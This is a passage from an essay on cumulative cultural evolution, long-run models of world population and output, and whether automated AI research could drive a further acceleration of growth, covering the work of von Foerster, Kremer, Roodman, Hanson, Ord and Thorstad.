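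An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students build planes, most of them in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain saw the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation before building one. Over the eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres in chains where students saw one person's planes, but did not improve reliably where they saw planes from two or four people. Students who worked alone, building eight planes each, gained 1.38 metres.

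The larger groups had better planes to copy, but their members copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues made everyone study every plane, including the bad ones, and suspect this overloaded participants' memory. Derex's students could concentrate on the best design. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since extra people help if learners can find the best example and ignore the rest. We can also learn little about populations of thousands from groups of four.

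More connection can also slow innovation. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which students could improve a technology or combine two that had developed separately. Highly connected groups converged on similar solutions, which left them less to combine, and they innovated more slowly than less connected groups. In models of this process, innovations accumulate fastest at an intermediate level of contact, where groups can learn from one another but remain different.

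### When accumulation began

Stone provides the longest record because most other materials rot. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites. To estimate what toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture, they examined chimpanzee tools, the work of inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random, which took one to six steps.

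Tools made before 1.8 million years ago took two to four steps to make, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back*. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives four to seven steps for tools made between then and 600,000 years ago, and five to eighteen for later ones. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, roughly twice the age of our species.

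The true date could be earlier. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) lists systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago and definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago, neither of which is included in a count of steps in stone tools. Key also describes a feedback loop between culture and biology. Useful tools favoured people whose bodies suited them to toolmaking, and their descendants could then make and use better tools. Gingerich's last phase of brain growth fits this account, because it began shortly before stone tools became much more complex. Brains and culture probably grew together for several hundred thousand years, and only in the last 10,000 years has culture advanced while brains shrank.

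Archaeologists have also argued over when people began to behave like modern humans. An older view held that art, ornaments, fine bone tools and long-distance exchange appeared together about 50,000 years ago, in a "human revolution". Richard Klein attributed it to a genetic change that affected the brain. In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the revolution never happened. They showed that these things had appeared in Africa one at a time, at scattered sites, over more than 200,000 years. On their account, the change looked sudden in Europe because modern humans arrived there with skills they already had.

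More recent finds mostly favour the gradual account. According to Key, barbed bone points date to 800,000 years ago, and a method of preparing a stone to yield a flake of a planned shape dates to around 300,000 years ago. A single genetic change 50,000 years ago cannot explain either, because both are older. Population growth does not clearly explain the timing of modern behaviour. A 2009 model by Adam Powell and colleagues attributed it to rising population density, but Vaesen and colleagues point to later genetic estimates in which Africa's population was shrinking when these behaviours spread there, and Europe's was at a historic low.

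### Plateaus, losses and bursts

Toolmaking improved unevenly, and for most of the last 3.3 million years toolmakers kept their knowledge but added very little to it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make stone tools. On the Indonesian island of Flores, stone tools became no more complex over about 95,000 years. *Complexity and technological evolution* uses this example to question whether technology has any general tendency to become more complex.

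Advances could also be temporary. Toolmakers in southern Africa made finely worked Still Bay points between about 77,000 and 70,000 years ago, and then the style disappeared. People may have lost the knowledge, or their needs or fashions may have changed, but either way they did not keep building on the technique. Modern humans had large brains and language for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so capable minds were not enough to start rapid growth.

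Over very long periods, though, progress sped up. The greatest number of steps used to make a stone tool rose from four to seven in the 1.2 million years before 600,000 years ago, which is less than one doubling. It has since risen to eighteen, more than one doubling in half the time. This fits the claim that growth has been superexponential, but three long periods are too few to establish it. Archaeologists may also find more of the complex tools from recent periods because more sites survive. The count becomes useless once people make their most complex tools from other materials, so population and economic output are the best long-run measures for the last 10,000 years.

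## World output and population over the long run: one accelerating curve or a few jumps

Over the long run, world output has grown faster as it got larger, as we would expect if population growth and better techniques reinforced each other. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Researchers disagree about how the growth rate rose. It may have followed a single accelerating curve, with farming and industry as bumps, or it may have stayed roughly level for long periods and jumped a few times. The two patterns have different implications for whether growth will speed up again, and how suddenly.

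### An equation for world population

World population from the first century to 1958 fits a very short equation, as von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found in *Doomsday* (1960). The usual assumption was that populations grow at a constant percentage rate. That works for creatures that don't affect one another: if two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, the two together also grow by 1%, whatever their size. But people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, so their growth rate may depend on how many of them there are. The equation allows for this with an extra exponent:

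dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

N is the number of people, and 1 + k is the exponent r from the general equation for growth that feeds on itself. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the best fit to 24 published population estimates had k at approximately 1. That makes r about 2, so the growth rate is proportional to population. With t as the year, the solution is

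N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, population becomes infinite near the end of 2026, when the denominator reaches zero. Population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. In 1527 there were 500 years left, so the formula has population doubling by 1777, again by 1902 and again by 1964.

The decimal date falls on Friday 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the exact day was a joke and that von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster wrote in the paper's discussion that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population under control.

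The day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. United Nations estimates show when the formula went wrong.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the forecast. Umpleby wrote to *Science* in 1987 that the population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms found that this was still true in 1994. The two curves diverged around 2000. Cohen's margin of error is too small to explain the difference, because moving the formula's date to the middle of 2032 without changing the other numbers would still give about 27 billion people in 2025.

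*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the missing limit on resources. I doubt this is the main reason, since birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993 for why growth might be proportional to population. His model combines three assumptions:

1. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land stays the same: Y = AP^α, with α between 0 and 1. Twice as many farmers on the same land produce less than twice as much food.
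2. Population grows until output per person falls to a subsistence level m, as Thomas Malthus argued. So Y/P = m, which means that A = mP^(1−α).
3. Everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea raises the whole world's technology by a given percentage: dA/dt = gPA.

By the third assumption, technology grows at the rate gP. By the second, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which is three times as fast if α is two thirds. Putting these together gives

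(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1−α)

More people have more ideas, the ideas help them grow more food, and the food supports more people. Henrich's model of skill left out this feedback, which depends on people being able to share an idea without using it up. A second plough costs as much as the first, but a better plough design can help every farmer who hears of it.

The result holds even if the third assumption is somewhat wrong. If existing technology doesn't help people find new ideas, so that dA/dt = gP, growth is still hyperbolic. With α at two thirds, the growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3) instead of P.

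Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Researchers usually report such tests with an exponent B, where the growth rate is proportional to size to the power B, so that r = 1 + B. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, both close to the model's prediction of 1.

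### Roodman's model of world output

Malthus's theory no longer describes most countries, where people have grown richer without having more children. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore studied gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year. His companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), uses a small example to show why output might accelerate even if people don't have more children as they grow richer.

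Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skill and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double each input. Doubling labour, machinery and skill doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Standard economic models don't produce this acceleration because technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model.

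History also includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added randomness, using mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Here Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ covers steady growth or decay that does not depend on size. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so a bad century can delay later growth.

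Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint archive in May 2026. The data run from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion. The best estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05). That makes r about 1.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Growth is hyperbolic but accelerates less sharply than in the 1960 equation.

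The median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. Other selections of the data gave medians between 2041 and 2060. Starting from 2019, the chance of no explosion in the fitted model is about one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

Like Ord, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. One omission is the supply of energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the economy is unstable in the long run and could either surge or collapse.

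The timing of growth in the model also depends heavily on chance. Roodman simulated many alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it had still not exploded by AD 5000. So even if a single law governed all of history, the date of the Industrial Revolution could have varied by thousands of years.

Even with this much freedom, the model fits some periods badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so growth in the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past. Since 1990, output has been consistently lower than predicted.

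World output has recently grown much more slowly than a hyperbolic model implies. In such a model without shocks, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × the current growth rate). If B is 0.55 and the explosion is 28 years away, as it was in Roodman's model in 2019, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

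The model does worse still on output per person. Roodman found that the median simulation exploded by 6600 BC, because real incomes barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly. When he started the output series a million years ago, the model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. One equation with fixed parameters seems unable to produce both the long period of little growth and the rapid growth that followed.

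### Why growth stopped accelerating

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Kremer's second assumption, that extra output produces extra people, no longer held. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. When Roodman fitted his model to population instead of output, the median date at which the model reached infinity was 2175.

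Growth in world output slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. That source of growth will eventually run out.

Falling birth rates explain much of the slowdown in total growth, but the richest countries present an older puzzle. Output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year over the same period. So income per person in one of the world's most advanced economies was growing exponentially even while world growth was accelerating. Roodman admits that no theory explains this steadiness as simply as shared ideas explain acceleration.

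Measured by population or world output, the acceleration stopped about sixty years ago, which is a problem for the view that an intelligence explosion has been under way since prehistory. The acceleration could resume if something made up for slower population growth, and AI systems that do research are an obvious candidate.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as three modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) rather than as a hyperbola. The overall growth rate rises only when a faster mode takes over from a slower one.

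A new mode can start as a small part of the economy and grow at its own rate until it becomes the largest part. To combine an old mode of size x with a new one of size y, Hanson used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A larger value makes the change more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting quickly, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

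Hanson also included an earlier period, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Moravec estimated that nervous systems grew more than twice as fast.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
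| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. A simple sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8%, but needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years that Hanson found hard to interpret.

Hanson calculated that if the next growth mode were faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the change is much less certain. His estimates were 1976, 1996 and various dates between 2067 and 2120, depending on which past mode he used for comparison and how he measured its length.

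I would not put much weight on the estimate of weeks, because it rests on only three ratios, and the oldest compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of an economy. The 6.3-year doubling time also has yet to appear in the data. Hanson's explanation was that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition. But his formula gives growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, halfway through that transition and midway between the rates for farming and industry. Growth averaged only 3.7% over the preceding two decades, so Hanson's model, like Roodman's, has overestimated recent growth.

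Hanson tested the method using only data from before 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version with three modes, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was almost the same as with later data. Industry had already begun by 1900, so this test does not show that the method can predict a new mode.

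### How reliable the early figures are

All these models depend on population estimates for periods when few societies counted their people. China and Rome held censuses, and historians can estimate how many people a given kind of farming could support, but beyond that they have to guess. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the most widely used source, acknowledged half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

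Published totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because many authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. A database made for climate research gives an uncertainty of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

The prehistoric figures are even less reliable. Hanson's hunting mode relies on estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The smaller number comes from genetics, which can estimate how many people left descendants but not how many were alive. The larger one comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman noticed that its arithmetic is wrong. Weiss assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which makes 9.65 million people, not half a million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000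 BC, by which time the population should have doubled three more times. Either the density or the total must be wrong, and Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error.

Estimates of early output add little evidence beyond the population figures. For years before 1500, Roodman mostly multiplied population by an income per person close to subsistence, which he assumed rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person therefore falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. The economist Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth. His estimates rise substantially between the years 1 and 1000, while those of the economic historian Angus Maddison fall.

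Roodman tested how much such errors matter by lowering all the figures, cutting the oldest most, and then raising them in the same way. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. This is a useful check against a general bias in the early estimates, but not against one date being too high and the next too low, which could create or hide an acceleration between them.

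### Can the data decide?

Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel then took the usual figures at face value and estimated the exponent, which is above zero if the growth rate rises with population. He started with data from 10,000 BC and repeated the estimate as he added later years. The exponent was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer intervals between population estimates, as is arguably right, the exponent was positive for most of the period. But that result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

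A positive exponent for the whole of history does not by itself show that growth accelerated continuously. A population that did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% every year would also produce a positive exponent, although its growth rate changed only once. To show that growth was already accelerating before industrialization, researchers need pre-industrial data, which are the least reliable figures they have.

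Garfinkel also looked at population estimates that archaeologists made by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Many of these show a burst of growth around the time intensive farming began in a region, followed by a long period of flat or falling population. That looks more like a jump than a smooth curve. But he thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are almost useless for settling the question.

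Garfinkel favours a single change in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which is also how most economic historians describe it. Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. Garfinkel asks why, if a larger population leads to more innovation, the change happened in Britain rather than in China, which had perhaps thirty times as many people but made little technical progress at the time.

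In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but thought this should only make people less certain, not favour jumps. The jumps model also has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, which has at most three. Hanson's version has eight, made up of a starting size and growth rate for each of three modes and a value of a for each of two transitions. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more possible histories, so it deserves less credit for fitting the real one. Hanson's comparison of 1.7% with 10% does not adjust for this.

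Christiano added that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, and that the data are best for that period. Garfinkel answered that a change lasting a few centuries need not produce neat exponentials, particularly when potatoes and maize from the Americas were raising populations in Europe and China at the same time.

Christiano also gave little weight to the contrast between Britain and China, because random variation in a model like Roodman's can easily move an industrial revolution by 500 years. China might therefore have had one a few centuries after Britain. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that the single curve explains very little about why industry began when and where it did.

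Much of the disagreement depends on how many people were alive in the year 1. Christiano imagines that population grew fivefold over the next 1,700 years. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold by the year 1. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible. An error well within the stated uncertainty could therefore remove the evidence for acceleration between the first farms and 1500.

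Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel's hypothesis was that the economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which means that B is 1. But any B above 0 eventually produces a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was valid. Garfinkel's estimate from the data up to 1700 ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value, and its upper end is very close to Roodman's, but it also includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Because the data are so poor, the failure to find a significant acceleration is weak evidence that there was none.

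Roodman also argued that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Read literally, it implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice. Still, he found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and said that his own model's poor fit to the nineteenth century suggested this.

Whether long-run growth looks like a curve or a few jumps may depend partly on scale. The economic historian Anton Howes observed in the same discussion that every invention eventually stops adding to growth. The first farmers to replace a plough with a tractor gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm that can use a tractor has one. Total growth looks smooth when many such improvements overlap, and stagnant when they are far apart.

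The record rules out a single exponential growth rate for all of history. I don't think we can determine from it whether growth accelerated steadily before 1500, and better statistical methods will not help much without better estimates of early populations.

### What each reading implies about another acceleration

If world output has followed one accelerating curve, the last sixty years are an exception to the usual acceleration. Growth would probably speed up again once something substituted for population growth. Christiano thinks the chance of an acceleration should depend on how much the economy has grown rather than how many years have passed, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of one. He sums up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not", but thinks even that is an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

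Under Hanson's model, steady growth is normal and gives almost no evidence about when the next jump will come. The jump could also be very quick. Hanson simulated a transition that became noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate was 6% higher than usual, enough to raise 3% growth to about 3.2%. A year earlier, the rate was less than 0.4% higher than usual. By 2047, the economy had grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

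People might still see such a change coming if they looked at the right part of the economy. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Christiano similarly describes an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth. Its growth would have been obvious well before it affected world output, the measure used in some definitions of take-off.

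A single jump in growth, with industry, gives the least reason to expect another. Growth may have sped up because people escaped particular limits, such as relying on plants and animals for most of their energy, and they can only escape those once. But AI might remove a different limit and speed growth up again. Garfinkel himself said that anyone convinced growth had jumped twice, with farming and again with industry, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

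Roodman pointed out that jumps could also lead to a singularity. If the next mode doubled the economy every few weeks, the one after that might arrive within days and double it in seconds. This extrapolates much too far from three ratios, but it shows that someone can believe in jumps without expecting a calm future. None of these readings gives a believable date, and the historical figures cannot show whether AI will be what speeds growth up again.

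## The feedback loop that drives growth, in human populations and in AI research

For most of history, growth sped up because better techniques fed more people, and the larger population then came up with further improvements. Automated AI research could form a similar loop, in which AI systems make AI software more efficient and companies can then run more automated researchers on the same chips. The same equation describes both loops and gives the conditions under which each accelerates.

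### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain how research produces growth. Ord uses it in this form:

dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponents λ and β represent two effects that slow research.

λ allows for duplicated effort. It is at most 1, and when it is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some repeat one another's work and others spend their time coordinating. β allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed team would improve technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers that percentage by about 29%, and at β = 1 it halves it.

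If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones attributes the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth. When the research workforce grows exponentially, technology grows at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, a workforce that grows by 2% a year produces 3% annual growth in technology.

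For a feedback loop, the number of researchers has to depend on technology. Suppose L grows in proportion to A^θ, where θ measures how strongly better technology increases the supply of researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λθ − β)

This is the general equation for growth that feeds on itself, with r = 1 + λθ − β. Growth accelerates if λθ exceeds β.

| Source of researchers | θ | r if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 |
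|---|---|---|
| Subsistence farming, where more food feeds more people | 3 | 2.75 |
| A fixed number of human researchers | 0 | 0.5 |
| AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips | 1 | 1.25 |

The 3 comes from Kremer's model, in which population grows three times as fast as technology if α is two thirds. The 1 comes from Ord's account of recent work on AI. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, C, can run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A, where A is now the software's efficiency. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so r = 1 + λ − β.

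The farmers' loop had stronger feedback than the AI research loop but ran far more slowly, because r determines whether growth speeds up, while k sets the pace. A small band of foragers or farmers produced very few new ideas in a century.

The human loop weakened when richer parents began having fewer children. Better technology no longer produced more people, so θ fell to zero or below. Countries made up for this by training a growing share of their people as scientists, but that share cannot rise forever. Automated research could restore the loop because more efficient software directly increases the supply of researchers, and nobody has to raise or educate them. Higher output could strengthen the loop further by paying for more research, much as extra food once supported more people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026)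 includes this economic loop.

Whether the AI loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). If λ is 0.75, r is 1.25 when β is 0.5, but only 0.75 when β is 1.

| Efficiency compared with the start | r = 0.75: total years | r = 1: total years | r = 1.25: total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 times | 25 | 10 | 5.2 |
| about 1 million times | 164 | 20 | 6.1 |

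The fast and slow cases are only about a year apart after three doublings, but more than 150 years apart after twenty. A fairly small error in β could therefore make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown.

Because A measures efficiency, this models only what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

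### Why r above 1 is not enough

In the last column of the table, efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years. Ord's main result is that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice there is always a generation time, because an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year, so that r is 2. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A instead gains A² in a single step at the end of each year, it reaches only 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This is much faster than exponential growth. But if the generation time is fixed, A stays finite on every date, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit into a finite period.

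Ord's theorem states exactly when growth is singular. Two things must both be true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- A grows without limit as the generations go on.

A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. Generations of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, but generations of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infinite total, even though they also approach zero. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little. If generation times shrink fast enough, A can become infinite even if each generation adds less than the one before, provided the additions have no finite total. If generation times shrink too slowly, larger improvements can't compensate.

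Solomonoff's example, in which successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, meets both conditions. Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double each time. A rise with the square of the number of generations would be enough, though a rise in direct proportion to that number would be too slow.

Now suppose that making a new generation of chips can never take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so computing speed is 16 times its starting level after 3.75 years. From then on it doubles every three months. There is no longer a singularity, but speed still grows 16-fold every year.

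Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are such a small part of the system that the gains would probably run out quickly.

If each generation of AI improves on the last by a constant factor, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations falls and the growth rate climbs. Once that time nears its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace. Finally, growth levels off, perhaps because training data run out or because neural networks have reached the best performance that the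 available chips allow. That ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

In this account, growth is superexponential only during the handover from people to machines. If AI improved by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, that would not be enough to conclude that a singularity was coming. Even if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points forever, AI capability would never become infinite.

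### Human generations are too long for a singularity

The theorem also applies to human history, although this is an inference and Ord applies it only to AI. In the old loop, extra food produced extra thinkers only after children had grown up, which takes most of twenty years. Population growth could therefore accelerate but never become singular. Adults can pass on a new technique much faster, but without more people to work on it, they face the same problem as any fixed team of researchers.

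Biology also limits the growth rate. If every woman had eight children who all survived, and had them at an average age of 28, the population would quadruple every 28 years, a growth rate of about 5% a year. In von Foerster's formula, population growth passes 5% a year in 2007. So the formula would have failed well before 2026 even if families had remained large.

The AI loop differs from the human one in that its generation time can shrink. A company can copy a trained AI system onto more chips almost immediately, so the delay between generations comes from research and training, and AI can shorten both. Human history shows that such a loop can accelerate, but it contains no example of one whose generation time fell by a large factor.

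### How large the returns to AI research are

The software loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, so researchers try to estimate the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Many of them call this ratio r. It is different from the exponent r, but both cross 1 at the same point.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below it. The data are also poor, because nobody has good measures of how much research went into AI software or how much that software improved.

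Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had argued earlier that year that a software-driven explosion was plausible. They considered AI systems that speed up their own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last, though they did not expect this to continue indefinitely. Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden then estimated the size and speed of such an explosion, using ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The model's inputs are guesses, but the results are useful because they describe a finite explosion, since three years of progress in one would be very disruptive but nothing like a singularity.

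Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the loop that produces more chips. The loops with the best odds are also likely to be the slowest, because companies can update software in days but need years to build a chip factory.

Loops can also reinforce each other. Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for software research and 0.6 for chip research, and AI can do both. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But better chips let more AI researchers work on software, and better software lets more of them work on chips. In the simplest version of Jones's equation with two fields, the ratios add up to 1.2, and growth accelerates.

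Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth across a network of research fields becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Their simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Ord's theorem implies that real growth would have to depart from the model before then, because building and training things takes time. Still, the simulation suggests that the loops could begin to reinforce each other before AI had automated much of the wider economy.

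### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks all such forecasts assume far too much growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The objection is much weaker against Davidson and Houlden's forecast of a few years of progress in a single year.

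Thorstad's best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

The models already include this effect, which β measures. Whether it prevents an explosion depends on its size, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it might not. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteen-fold, but chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, by increasing research effort eighteen-fold. Research effort therefore doubled only about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives a λ/β of about 5 in Jones's equation.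 That is probably too high, because the gains came partly from more expensive factories. Still, productivity can fall a long way in a field where an automated loop would accelerate.

A constant ratio is a strong assumption, and Thorstad's case is better here. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the returns, so measuring them over a limited range cannot confirm it or rule it out. This also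 weakens any confident prediction that the loop will fizzle.

Thorstad also points to chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in computing power. However, whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The objection also matters less for a labour explosion, which needs more AI researchers but not cleverer ones.

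A different kind of objection is that growth will run into physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power flows through them. Such limits mean that growth must end at some point, but we can't infer from them how much room is left, particularly in software.

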